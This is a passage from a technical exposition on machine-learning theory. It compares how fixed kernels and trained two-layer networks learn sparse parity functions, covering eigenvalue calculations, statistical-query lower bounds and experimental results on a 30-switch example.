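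Suppose the four relevant switches together get half the total weight. Each then has a share of 1/8 instead of 1/30, and the other 26 have 1/52 each. The product of the four shares rises by a factor of (30/8)⁴, or about 198. In the full series, the label's eigenvalue rises by nearly the same factor, from 4.6 × 10^-7 to 9.1 × 10^-5. The κ equation predicts that about 500 examples recover half of the label. This is only 60 times fewer than with equal weights, because the kernel still has to learn many simpler functions. Of the 500 units of learnability, about 320 go to the constant, the single switches and the pairs. Even a pair of irrelevant switches has an eigenvalue of 1.2 × 10^-4, larger than the label's.

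The eigenvalues of all the parities still add up to Φ(1), so increasing some means decreasing others. The eigenvalue of a parity of four irrelevant switches is now about a seventh of what it was. The label's eigenvalue would shrink by the same factor if the extra weight went to four wrong switches.

### Convolutional kernels

In images and sound, inputs that interact often lie close together. A convolutional network makes use of this by applying its hidden units to small patches of neighbouring inputs. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* works out the kernel of a one-layer network of this kind for ±1 inputs. Arrange the 30 switches in a circle, so that switch 30 is next to switch 1. There are 30 patches of q consecutive switches, one starting at each switch. The kernel is the average of a dot-product kernel over the patches,

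K(x, y) = (1/d) · Σ_j Φ(x_(j)·y_(j)/q),

where x_(j) is the patch that starts at switch j.

Within a patch every switch has a share of 1/q, and the switches outside it have none. A parity gets a contribution from each patch that contains all of its switches. If the shortest arc that covers them has length g, there are q + 1 − g such patches, and the eigenvalue is

μ_S = (q + 1 − g)/d · (eigenvalue of an order-k parity on a panel of q switches).

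For g > q it is zero.

With patches of ten switches and the ReLU function Φ from the running example, the parity of switches 3, 4, 5 and 6 lies in seven patches. Its eigenvalue is 7/30 × 5.4 × 10^-5, or 1.3 × 10^-5, about 28 times its value under the dot-product kernel. The panel's own label depends on switches 3, 8, 17 and 26, which span 22 positions, so no patch contains all four. The label's eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the kernel can't learn it from any number of examples. Only 2,520 of the 27,405 four-way parities fit inside a patch.

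Convolutional networks usually also pool, which means that they average the hidden values over neighbouring positions. Global pooling averages over all of them, and the kernel can then represent only functions that stay the same when every setting moves one place around the circle. The paper gives the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree k that has this symmetry and whose terms each fit inside a patch:

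| Kernel | Examples needed | d = 30, q = 10, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^k | 27,000 |
| Convolutional | d·q^(k−1) | 3,000 |
| Fully connected, global pooling | d^(k−1) | 900 |
| Convolutional, pooling over ω positions | d·q^(k−1)/ω | 600 (ω = 5) |
| Convolutional, global pooling | q^(k−1) | 100 |

These are growth rates, so the last column is more reliable for ratios between kernels than for actual numbers. Pooling saves at most a factor of d, whatever the degree. Small patches save a factor of d/q for every degree above the first, so they help more with high-order interactions.

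Misiakiewicz and Mei tested their predictions on inputs with 30 coordinates. Their target was the sum of the products x_i x_{i+1} x_{i+2} over all 30 positions, scaled to variance 1. The five kernels learned it in the predicted order, and each kernel's error fell at around the predicted number of examples. They then reversed the sign of every second product. The fully connected and plain convolutional kernels did as well as before, and the kernel with local pooling did worse. The two kernels with global pooling had errors that never fell below 1, because the alternating target is orthogonal to every function that is unchanged by cyclic shifts of the coordinates.

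The formula for local pooling explains the intermediate result. Averaging over five positions multiplies the eigenvalue of a pattern that repeats identically around the circle by 5, and the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern by 1/5. The average factor over all patterns is exactly 1, so pooling also only redistributes a fixed total among the eigenvalues. Global pooling cannot learn even the parity of switches 3 to 6, which fits inside a patch. The best approximation that is unchanged by shifts is the average of the parity's 30 shifted copies, which leaves an error of 0.97.

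*Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) describes the functions of a kernel with one convolutional layer as sums of terms that each depend on a single patch, so they include no interactions between patches. A second layer with a quadratic kernel adds terms that depend on pairs of patches. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer kernel with a linear second layer, which adds no interactions, classified 80.9 per cent of test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent with a quadratic second layer and 87.9 per cent with an exponential one, which includes interactions of every order. So image labels depend on interactions between patches, and pairs account for most of the gain in accuracy.

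### Depth trades the order of an interaction against its distance

With more layers, distant inputs can interact, but how hard these interactions are to learn depends on the distance. Xiao calculated this dependence for convolutional kernels whose patches do not overlap. The layers of such a network form a tree. With 10,000 inputs, for example, the first level could join the inputs in groups of ten, the second could join those groups in tens, and so on, until the fourth level joins the last ten groups into the output. Each node averages its ten branches and applies a nonlinear function, so each branch has a tenth of the weight of the node above it.

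As d grows, the eigenvalue of an interaction is proportional to 10^-b, where b is the number of branches in the smallest tree that connects its inputs to the output. Four inputs in the same group of ten need four branches to reach their common node and three more to reach the output, which gives 10^-7. Four inputs in different top-level groups share no branches, so the tree has 16 and the eigenvalue is 10^-16, the same as a fully connected network's 10,000^-4.

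| Position of the four inputs | Fully connected | One layer of 100 patches, then dense layers | Four levels of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same group of ten | 10^-16 | 10^-10 | 10^-7 |
| Two and two, far apart | 10^-16 | 10^-12 | 10^-10 |
| All four far apart | 10^-16 | 10^-16 | 10^-16 |

(The entries leave out constant factors.)

Xiao writes the eigenvalue as d^(-L), where the "learning index" L is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. The frequency index comes from the branches that end at the interacting inputs and grows with the order of the interaction. The spatial index comes from the branches higher up and grows with the distance between those inputs. With about d^r examples, the kernel learns the functions whose learning index is below r and none of those above it.

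Xiao compares the highest-order interactions between two patches that different networks can learn from d^2.8 examples. A fully connected network learns interactions up to order 2, and a network with one convolutional layer and patches of size √d learns them up to order 3. Replacing the dense layers with two more convolutional layers raises the kernel's limit to order 4, but only for patches that are close together. With ten layers and filters of size d^0.1, the limit is order 17 for neighbouring patches. Xiao's experiments with 256 inputs in patches of four agreed well with the theory, both for kernels and for finite trained networks.

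The theorem assumes that each patch lies on a sphere, that the patches are independent and that the activations have no missing orders. None of these kernels makes it easier to learn an interaction between inputs that are all far apart.

### Inputs with unequal variance

A dot-product kernel weights coordinates unequally, with no change of architecture, if some inputs vary more than others. If coordinate i takes the values +s_i and −s_i instead of ±1, its term in the inner product is multiplied by s_i², so its weight is proportional to its variance.

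*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* proposes a matching rule for Gaussian inputs, in which the eigenvalue of a product of Hermite polynomials is approximately a coefficient set by its total degree, multiplied by each input's variance raised to that input's degree in the product. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) proved upper and lower bounds of this form for inner-product kernels, with constants that do not depend on d.

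In images and other signals, the variances of the inputs commonly follow a power law, with the i-th variance proportional to i^-α. If there are 1,000 inputs, α = 1, and the variances add up to 1, the product of the variances of x₁ and x₂ is 0.0089, which is 67 times the variance of x₁₀₀₀. The product of the variances of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is also larger than the variance of x₁₀₀₀, so the kernel may learn some interactions before it learns some single inputs.

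With equal variances, the eigenvalues of successive orders differ by about a factor of d. For small α, the gaps between the lowest orders remain, but the higher orders overlap. For α above 1/2, all the gaps close. The effective dimension (the total variance divided by the largest single variance) grows as d^(1−α) for α below 1. Wortsman and Loureiro show for a related family of kernels that the effective dimension replaces d in the number of examples needed. With d = 10,000 and α = 1/2, the effective dimension is about 200.

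Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, asked whether the power law survives a random layer of finite width. For Gaussian inputs with α above 1 and a polynomial activation of degree p, they proved that the j-th largest eigenvalue of the random features is of order

(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α,

for nearly all j up to the number of features. The activation creates products of up to p inputs, yet the exponent α stays the same. The reason is a count. The variance of a product of inputs depends on the product of their positions in the ranking, and the number of lists of p positions whose product is at most X grows only as X·log^(p−1) X. So most products have a very small variance, and the large eigenvalues belong to those of a few high-variance inputs. In their experiments, the decay was similar for ReLU and for CIFAR-10 images, which the theorem does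 not cover.

Unequal input variances help a kernel method learn a parity only if the parity's own inputs have the large variances. Nitanda, Oko and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Improved Statistical and Computational Complexity of the Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. They stretch the k relevant inputs by a factor of d^(α/2), which gives each about 1/d_eff of the total variance, where d_eff = d^(1−α). The unequal-weights formula then predicts an eigenvalue of order d_eff^-k, and they prove that a kernel method needs on the order of d_eff^k examples. With 10,000 inputs, α = 1/2 and k = 4, stretching reduces the requirement from about 10^16 examples to about 10^8, up to constant factors. The exponent is still k, which a network that learns its features can avoid.

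### Data in which a parity resembles something simpler

So far the inputs have been independent and as often positive as negative. If they aren't, a parity can overlap with simpler functions. If each switch is up 75 per cent of the time, its average is m = 0.5, and it can be written as x_i = m + √(1 − m²)·z_i, where z_i has mean zero and variance 1. Multiplying out the four-switch label gives terms of every degree from 0 to 4 in the z_i. Only 32 per cent of the label's weight is at degree 4, and 26 per cent is at degree 2 or lower. If each switch is up 95 per cent of the time, 98 per cent of the weight is at degree 2 or lower. A kernel that learns only the low degrees would then predict most labels correctly.

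Lavie and Ringel (2024) give an extreme example in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*. If d is even and all d switches always match in the training data, their parity is always +1 and is trivial to learn. But the fitted function is then a constant. On uniformly random settings its test error is 2, because it is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 4 each time.

They therefore train on the real data but measure the result on an idealised distribution that shares the kernel's symmetries. For the panel this is the uniform distribution, and their bound takes only a few steps. The fitted function is f̂(x) = Σ_i c_i K(X_i, x) with c = (G + δI)⁻¹Y. Averaging K(X_i, x)·χ_S(x) over uniform settings x gives μ_S·χ_S(X_i), so the coefficient of f̂ on the parity is μ_S·Σ_i c_i χ_S(X_i). The matrix G has no negative eigenvalues, so the vector c is at most √n/δ long. The list of values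 χ_S(X_i) has length √n. The coefficient is therefore at most

n·μ_S/δ,

wherever the training inputs came from. On the panel with δ = 1, learning half of the true parity takes at least 1.09 million examples, even if a much smaller training set is enough for accurate predictions on data like the training data. The bound becomes useless as the ridge goes to zero.

Real images have both unequal variances and correlated inputs, and theory can still predict how a kernel learns from them. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* does so in three steps:

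1. Measure the covariance matrix of the images. Its principal directions replace the individual inputs, and the variance along each direction gives its weight.
2. Compute the approximate eigenvalues with the product rule, and use the labels to estimate the target's coefficient on each Hermite polynomial.
3. Put both into the equations for the test error, of the same kind as the κ equation.

This avoids building or diagonalising a kernel matrix. The predicted curves matched those of kernel regression on tasks such as telling deer from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. For polynomials of up to degree 4 on small ImageNet images, the method also predicted the number of examples needed, including the constant factors. These results suggest that, for these kernels, the covariance captures most of what matters about the inputs.

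### Weights learned from the labels

On the panel, neither the positions of the switches nor their variances reveal which four matter. Only the labels do. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, use the labels to choose the weights, by refitting the kernel several times:

1. Start with a weight of 1 on every input.
2. Draw n fresh examples and run kernel ridge regression with the current weights.
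3. For each input, average the squared derivative of the fitted function with respect to that input over the training examples. This is the input's new weight.
4. Add a small constant to every weight, then rescale the weights so that they add up to d.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The constant in step 4 matters because an input with weight zero would not affect the next fit, so its weight would stay at zero in every later round.

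The method works because a kernel can find relevant inputs with far fewer samples than it needs to predict well. On ±1 inputs, the average squared derivative of a function with respect to input i is the sum of its squared coefficients on all parities that contain i. Zhu and colleagues proved that if n is between d^p and d^(p+1/2), the fitted function's averages approach those of the part of the target with degree at most p. The test error may still be large, since the fit misses everything above degree p.

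Consider the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with d inputs and somewhat more than d examples per round. In the first round, the kernel learns x₁ and almost nothing else, so x₁ gets a large weight, say half the total. The product of x₁'s and x₂'s shares of the weight rises from 1/d² to about 1/(4d), which makes x₁x₂ about as easy to learn as a single input was, so the second round finds x₂. If x₁ and x₂ together have half the weight, the product for x₁x₂x₃ rises from 1/d³ to about 1/(32d), and the third round finds x₃. By the fourth round, most of the weight is on these three inputs, and the kernel can learn the rest of the target from few examples. Such targets are called staircases because learning each term makes the next one easier to learn.

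(The one-layer ReLU kernel could not finish this task, because it misses the third-order term under any weights. Zhu and colleagues used a Laplace kernel, which has every order.)

Leap complexity describes the targets that the method can learn. For a given order of a target's terms, each term's jump is the number of its inputs that no earlier term contains. The leap complexity is the largest jump, using the order that makes this largest jump as small as possible. The staircase has leap complexity 1. Removing its x₁ term leaves x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has leap complexity 2 because two inputs must appear at once.

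The method can learn any target of leap complexity p in a bounded number of rounds, each with slightly more than d^(p−1/2) examples, provided the target has bounded degree and depends on few enough inputs. If a target contains steps that are too large, the method learns only the terms it can reach. With p = 1, it would learn the first three terms of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ but not x₃x₄x₆, which adds two new inputs.

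In one experiment, the target was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 500 inputs. Ordinary kernel regression picked out only x₁ and x₂. The reweighted kernel also found x₃ and x₄ within ten rounds, using only about 270 examples per round. Across 121 classification tasks on real tabular data, its average accuracy was 84.7 per cent, against 80.0 for random forests and 78.5 for neural networks. A related method, the recursive feature machine, which can also reweight combinations of inputs, reached 85.2 per cent.

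The lower bound for fixed kernels does not apply here, because the weights in each round depend on the labels from earlier rounds. A pure parity still gives this method very little information to start from. The panel's label has a single term with four new inputs, so its leap complexity is 4, and the requirement falls only from d⁴ to d^3.5.

We can measure how much the fitted function depends on a switch on the panel by flipping that switch in random new settings, halving each change in the function, and averaging the squares. This is a discrete version of the derivative in step 3. With 1,000 examples and equal weights, the formulas for kernel regression give a relevant switch a value only about 0.0002 higher than an irrelevant one, while chance differences between switches are around 0.01. With 5,000 examples, the values are 0.023 for a relevant switch and 0.013 for an irrelevant one, and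 chance differences are about 0.0014. The four relevant switches then stand out clearly, although the test error is still 0.95. A kernel with half its weight on them would need only about 500 more examples to recover half of the label.

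## How much better trained networks do

In a two-layer network, every hidden unit has its own weight on every switch, and gradient descent changes these weights in response to the labels. On a parity, this resembles the reweighted kernel of the last section, except that each unit gets its weights from a gradient instead of from a fitted function. For large d, networks trained this way need fewer examples than any fixed kernel, but the number they need still grows as a power of d, and that power rises with k.

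### How the first gradient step finds the relevant switches

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain the mechanism with a single ReLU unit. All its weights start at 1, so its output is max(x₁ + … + x_d, 0). The loss is minus the label times the output. Write g(x) for the unit's gate, which is 1 when the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A gradient step then changes the weight on switch i in proportion to

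E[y · x_i · g(x)].

Since the label y is the parity χ_S(x) and x_i² = 1, multiplying y by x_i removes switch i from the product if i is in S and adds it otherwise. So the step on a relevant weight is the gate's coefficient on a parity of k − 1 switches, and the step on an irrelevant weight is the gate's coefficient on a parity of k + 1 switches.

The gate is essentially one half plus half a majority vote. The majority's coefficient on a single parity of odd order j shrinks as d^(-j/2). On the 30-switch panel, the gate's coefficient is −0.0025 on each three-way parity and +0.00028 on each five-way parity. The weights on switches 3, 8, 17 and 26 therefore move nine times as far as the other 26 weights, and in the opposite direction, even though a single ReLU unit cannot represent the label.

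The learner estimates the average from n examples, with an error of about 0.76/√n per weight. The estimate is useful once this error is well below the coefficient of order k − 1, which has size d^(-(k−1)/2). That takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, while a kernel needs on the order of d^k.

The NTK contains the same information but dilutes it by giving the features of all d switches equal weight, when only k of the switches are relevant. These features include x_i·g(x) for every switch i and every hidden unit. If switch i is relevant, such a feature has a squared overlap of order d^-(k−1) with the label. Averaging over all d switches lowers the eigenvalue by another factor of d, to order d^-k. Gradient descent on the network itself avoids this extra factor because it increases the weights on the relevant switches.

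At small d, constant factors favor the kernel. On the 30-switch panel, this single unit needs about 1.2 million examples for its one step to separate the relevant weights from the others by four standard deviations of the sampling error, while the one-layer ReLU kernel recovers half of the label from 30,000. Doubling the panel to 60 switches multiplies the unit's requirement by about 9 and the kernel's by 19, so the two requirements become equal at around 1,000 switches. Real networks do much better than this single unit on small problems because they have many units and can use each example many times.

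### From the right switches to the parity

Once the large weights are on the right switches, the rest is easy. Let s = x₃ + x₈ + x₁₇ + x₂₆. The label is +1 when s is −4, 0 or 4 and −1 when s is −2 or 2, so it is a zigzag function of one number. With σ the ReLU function, four hidden units and a constant reproduce it exactly:

1 − σ(s + 4) + 2σ(s + 2) − 2σ(s) + 2σ(s − 2).

In general k units are enough, whatever the value of d.

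The loss barely changes while the network is finding the relevant inputs. Barak and colleagues show why with a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs with one relevant input per group. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 4, if all four weights start at 0.1, they take 37.5 units of time to reach 0.2 and only 12 more to reach 1. When d is large, the network's classification error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of the time before it converges.

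Barak and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on parities with d = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, drawing fresh examples at every step. They tried 15 combinations of architecture and width, from two-layer ReLU networks to single units with an oscillating activation, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every setting, with at least one learning rate, at least 5 of the 25 random trials reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. Most loss curves stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly.

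If the networks found the parity by random guessing, some would succeed early. None did in a million trials, and the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights rather than on the examples drawn. Both findings are consistent with the relevant weights growing steadily. For larger d, training time rose faster than the power law that fitted the small cases, so these experiments do not establish how training time scales.

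### What a parity costs different learners

The labels provide enough information to identify the right set of four from few examples. Each label is one bit, and singling out one of the panel's 27,405 sets takes about 15 bits. About 20 examples usually leave only the right set, and 30 almost always do. In general the minimum is about k·log d examples, but a learner that uses so few has to search through about d^k sets.

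When labels are noise-free, Gaussian elimination is a fast alternative for parities of any order. Let b_i be 1 when switch i is down and 0 when it is up. The label is −1 if the sum of b_i over the relevant switches is odd and +1 if it is even, so each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in d unknowns that mark which switches matter. On the panel, about 32 random examples give 30 independent equations, which are enough to solve for the unknowns.

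This method fails when labels are noisy. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 30 equations are all correct with probability 4 per cent, so on the panel one can try again with new examples until they are. With 300 inputs the probability is about 2 in 10^14. Barak and colleagues note that learning sparse parities from noisy labels is widely believed to take a number of steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this.

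*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fully connected network trained by a gradient method can learn a k-bit parity, for any k, from d^(k−1) examples, up to powers of log d. This is the best proven result for such networks that covers every k.

| Learner | Growth with d | d = 30, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all sets | k·log d | about 20 |
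| Linear equations, noise-free labels | d | about 32 |
| Two-layer network with sign gradient descent | d^(k−1) | 27,000 |
| Dot-product kernel | d^k | 29,800 for half the label |

The network's entry is d^(k−1) without the constant or logarithmic factors. It is close to the kernel's entry because the kernel's d^k is multiplied by about 1/k!, which is 1/24 here.

### The limit on noisy gradients

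For a broad class of gradient methods, a statistical-query bound rules out reducing the required number of examples to d by improving the network or the training schedule. In this setting, the learner receives only averages over the input distribution, each with an error of up to τ. Edelman and colleagues state the bound for gradient descent on a model h with r parameters, trained for T steps.

For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to one parameter is

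E[h(x)·h′(x)] − E[y·h′(x)],

where h′ is the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter. Only the second term depends on the labels. It is the overlap of the target with a function whose values Edelman and colleagues take to be at most 1 in size. By Parseval's theorem, the squared overlaps of that function with all the parities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² parities have an overlap larger than τ.

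Over the whole of training there are r·T such functions, so fewer than r·T/τ² parities ever cause a change in the gradient that exceeds the error. If there are more parities of order k than that, the errors can hide the labels of at least one of them. The weights then move exactly as they would if every label were zero. To succeed with probability δ on every parity of order k, training therefore needs

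r·T/τ² ≥ ½·δ·C(d, k).

This is the same counting argument that limits fixed kernels, applied to gradients instead of features.

A gradient averaged over B examples has an error of about 1/√B, so 1/τ² is roughly B. If every step uses fresh examples, T·B is the total number of examples n, and the bound becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

(number of weights) × n ≥ C(d, k).

A two-layer network has d weights per hidden unit. If its width does not depend on d, it needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, and Kou and colleagues achieve this.

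The bound is weak for the panel, where a network of 512 units has about 16,000 weights and the bound is less than one example. But it grows quickly with the order of the parity. With 100 inputs, a million weights and one pass over the data, learning a parity of 10 inputs takes at least about 9 million examples, and learning a parity of 20 takes at least about 3 × 10^14. High-order parities are therefore hard for networks trained with noisy gradients as well as for kernels.

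The proof lets an adversary choose the errors within ±τ, whereas real sampling errors are random. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversary with random noise and reached a similar conclusion for full-gradient or large-batch training. With polynomial limits on network size, number of steps and gradient precision, such training learns a random parity of order k only if k stays constant as d grows. This holds for any initial weights that do not depend on the target.

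They also proved that training on one example at a time can escape the limit. For any learning problem that some efficient algorithm solves, they constructed initial weights from which single-example gradient descent matches that algorithm's accuracy. Such a network can learn parities of every order. But its initial weights amount to a program, so the result does not apply to networks that start from random weights.

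### What the proofs for networks assume

Barak and colleagues prove a weaker result for complete training than their mechanism suggests. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss on parities of even order, with every initial weight equal to +1 or −1. The width depends on k but not on d. However, each batch has about d^k examples and the number of steps grows with d, for a total of about d^(k+1) examples. A kernel needs fewer, so the proved advantage is in network size, since a fixed-feature model would need on the order of d^k features.

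Kou and colleagues remove two factors of d by using the activation σ(z) = z^k, fixing the output weights at ±1, and training with the loss 1 − y·f(x). With this activation, the gradient on an irrelevant weight averages exactly zero at every step, because (w·x)^(k−1) contains no parity of order k + 1. The gradient on a relevant weight averages k! times a product of the unit's other relevant weights.

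The update uses only the sign of each gradient and sets small gradients to zero, so the relevant weights keep their size while weight decay shrinks the others. About log d steps are enough, but each batch needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples because the random part of each example's gradient has a typical size of d^((k−1)/2). The proof allows k to grow up to about √d and assumes that the learner knows k, because the activation function depends on it.

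Standard training has a proof for k = 2. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trains both layers of a ReLU network together, with the logistic loss and minibatches, on the label −x₁x₂. About d examples are enough, up to powers of log d, whereas a kernel needs about d². The proof divides training into two phases:

- At first the network's output is tiny, so the units hardly affect one another. A random unit has only about 1/√d of its length in the useful direction of the x₁–x₂ plane, but in many units this part grows exponentially and dominates after a number of steps proportional to log d.
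- Then the output weights of the aligned units grow along with their hidden weights. These units outgrow all the others, and training balances them across the four combinations of x₁ and x₂.

The theorem guarantees only that the error tends to zero as d grows. According to Kou and colleagues, an error of ε requires d to be at least exp((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. If C were 1, an error of 0.1 would require d to be at least about 22,000.

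Changing the input distribution can remove the dependence on d^k. Daniely and Malach draw half of the inputs uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant switches are either all up or all down, and the rest are random. Here k is odd. When the relevant switches all agree, their product equals each one of them, so over the whole mixture the label has an overlap of ½ with every relevant switch. The first gradient step finds this overlap directly. (With even k, the product would always be +1 in that half, and the overlap would vanish.)

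Gradient descent then provably learns the parity with a number of hidden units polynomial in k, for k up to about d^(1/10). The proof uses exact gradients, as if the data were unlimited. Fixed features still do badly on the uniform half, so their average hinge loss stays near ½ or above unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in k.

Malach and colleagues sharpen the comparison by mixing uniform inputs with inputs whose bits are each 1 with 75 per cent probability. Gradient descent learns the parity perfectly, while kernels of reasonable size do barely better than always predicting zero. However, the model they train combines a linear predictor with a component that outputs the parity of whichever bits have large weights, so it isn't an ordinary network.

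They also prove a limit on such separations. If a model's output is zero at the start and approximate gradient descent reaches a small error, then the model's tangent kernel at the start must already do at least slightly better than predicting zero. In their setting, gradient descent can amplify a small initial advantage of the kernel, but it can't reach a small error without one.

| Result | Inputs | Order k | Width | Examples |
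|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | uniform | even | depends only on k | d^(k+1) |
| Kou and colleagues | uniform | up to about √d | about 2^k | d^(k−1) |
| Glasgow | uniform | 2 | at least a power of log d | d |
| Daniely and Malach | half uniform, half matching | odd | polynomial in k | exact gradients |

The last column leaves out logarithms and the dependence on the error.

### Trading width for examples

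The statistical-query bound depends on the number of weights times the number of examples, so a wider network might need less data. Edelman and colleagues prove that extra width can reduce the data needed. Each hidden unit in their network starts with weight 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the others. For a unit that happens to include all the relevant inputs, the problem has s inputs instead of d, so its gradient is clearer.

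On the panel with s = 10, one unit in 130 includes all four relevant switches. For such a unit, the gate's coefficient on a three-way parity is 0.0137, which is 5.5 times the value for a unit that starts with all 30 switches. Finding the relevant switches therefore takes about a thirtieth as many examples.

The theorem covers even k and requires a width of about (d/s)^k and about (s/k)^(k−1)·d² examples. When s is proportional to d, the width does not depend on d and the number of examples grows as d^(k+1), as in Barak and colleagues' theorem. When s is constant, about d² examples are enough but the width grows as d^k. Extra units give the network more attempts at a good starting point, which is the opposite of their role in the NTK limit, where they fix the features in advance.

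Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs of two-layer networks. The networks had widths from 10 to 100,000 and trained on between 100 and a million examples, with each example used many times. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. Many runs succeeded with far fewer than d^k examples. In some of these, the network first memorised the training set and only much later began to predict new inputs correctly, a pattern called grokking. More data occasionally made narrow networks less likely to succeed.

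Starting each unit with only two nonzero weights worked best in the smaller tests. Wide networks with such sparse starting weights also did well on some of 16 real tabular classification tasks, occasionally beating tuned random forests.

A network that can express a parity may still be too small to discover it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure the gap. They define a network's effective width as the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden units, so identical units count once. A parity needs an effective width of only about k once the relevant inputs are known. To discover it from gradients with an error of up to τ, a network must start with an effective width of about

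d^(k−1)·τ²,

up to logarithms and constants that depend on k.

The lower bound applies to training rules that leave the hidden weights unchanged when every reported gradient is zero. The general argument gives only d^(k−2)·τ². The sharper bound uses the symmetry of parities under sign flips and measures the effective width after replacing every hidden weight by its absolute value. The construction for the matching upper bound has each unit pool s inputs, and a single round of gradients then identifies the relevant inputs.

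If N fresh examples reduce the squared error to about 1/N, then effective width times the number of examples must reach about d^(k−1), which is 27,000 on the panel. This assumes the hidden units barely change while the examples accumulate. In their experiments on parities of order 3 with 5 to 11 inputs, the effective width summed over training grew roughly as d², as predicted, but d² varies by less than a factor of five over this range.

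### A direct comparison on the same data

In July 2026, Ganguli and Constantinescu trained a network and an NTK on the same parity problems, with uniform inputs, d = 30 or 50, and k = 3 or 4. The network had two layers and 512 ReLU units. They trained it with Adam for 3,000 steps, each on the full training set, and kept the best of three random starts. The kernel was a depth-4 NTK with a bias and a fixed ridge of 10^-4. Each entry below is the median of three runs on 5,000 new inputs. The fourth column gives the lowest average error that any dot-product kernel can reach, 1 − n/C(d, k), and is not from their experiment.

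| d | k | Examples | Limit for dot-product kernels | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 5.0 × 10^-3 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 5.0 × 10^-5 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 2.8 × 10^-4 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 3.2 × 10^-7 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 5.6 × 10^-3 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 6.8 × 10^-2 |

The network learned all of these parities at least approximately, while the kernel learned almost nothing except in the second row. Ganguli and Constantinescu describe the gap as four to six orders of magnitude, but only two of the six rows show a gap that large. The ratio is about 15,000 in the second row and about 3 million in the fourth. In the other rows it ranges from 16 to about 3,800.

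Part of the kernel's error comes from its settings. The ridge was not tuned for the parities, and its value of 10^-4 is large compared with the relevant eigenvalues. The second row has more examples than three-way parities, so the counting limit does not explain the kernel's error of 0.76. In the rows with k = 4, however, no choice of ridge or depth could have brought the kernel's error close to the network's. The results show that the network does better on these parities, but the exact ratios do not apply to kernels in general.

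The network reached an error of 2.8 × 10^-4 on the panel's problem with 5,000 examples, fewer than d^(k−1). This does not conflict with the statistical-query bound, because the network was trained on every example 3,000 times. With about 16,000 weights, 3,000 steps and a precision set by 5,000 examples, r·T/τ² is about 2 × 10^11, far above the number of parities, 27,405. The d^(k−1) requirement applies to narrow networks trained on each example once.

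As a control, they repeated the comparison on smooth functions of one variable, cos(qπz) with q from 1 to 5. They chose the ridge by validation and gave the network 2,048 units and a more careful optimiser. With few examples the two methods were about equally good, though the network was ahead at q = 1 with 50 examples, with an error of 2.5 × 10^-6 against the kernel's 3.4 × 10^-5. With 5,000 examples the kernel was about 10,000 times more accurate, with an error of around 10^-11 against the network's 10^-7. The parity results therefore do not show that networks beat kernels in general.

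The experiments also included a sawtooth wave, which a network of depth L with two units per layer can represent exactly. For L of 5 or more, none of the trained networks did better than predicting the average, whatever their depth, width, activation or optimiser. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn a function even when a small network can represent it.

### A claim that the number of examples is polynomial in d

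To explain the network's success, Ganguli and Constantinescu state that a two-layer network learns a parity of order k from poly(d)·2^O(k) examples, and credit the result to Glasgow. The power of d here does not depend on k. If this result were correct for uniform inputs and ordinary training, high-order parities would be far easier for networks to learn than the results above suggest.

Glasgow's theorem covers only k = 2, where the expression is a polynomial in d. For larger k, the claim conflicts with the statistical-query bound, at least for training that uses each example once. If the number of weights and the number of examples were each d³·2^k, then with a million inputs and k = 20 their product would be about 10^48, far less than the number of parities of order 20, which is about 4 × 10^101.

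The supplement to their paper states that the width is also poly(d)·2^O(k) and cites Edelman and colleagues as well. Edelman and colleagues need only about d² examples, but their network's width grows as d^k. If the power of d may depend on k, the claim is consistent with the bound but no longer shows an advantage over kernels. None of this affects the measurements in the table.

### Why the NNGP kernel does not depend on the labels

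A network's features can also respond to the labels without training. In a Bayesian neural network, every weight has a Gaussian prior, which is updated using the labels. Given the hidden weights, the output is a Gaussian process whose kernel is an average over the N hidden units. The labels can therefore, in principle, change the kernel by making some hidden weights more likely than others.

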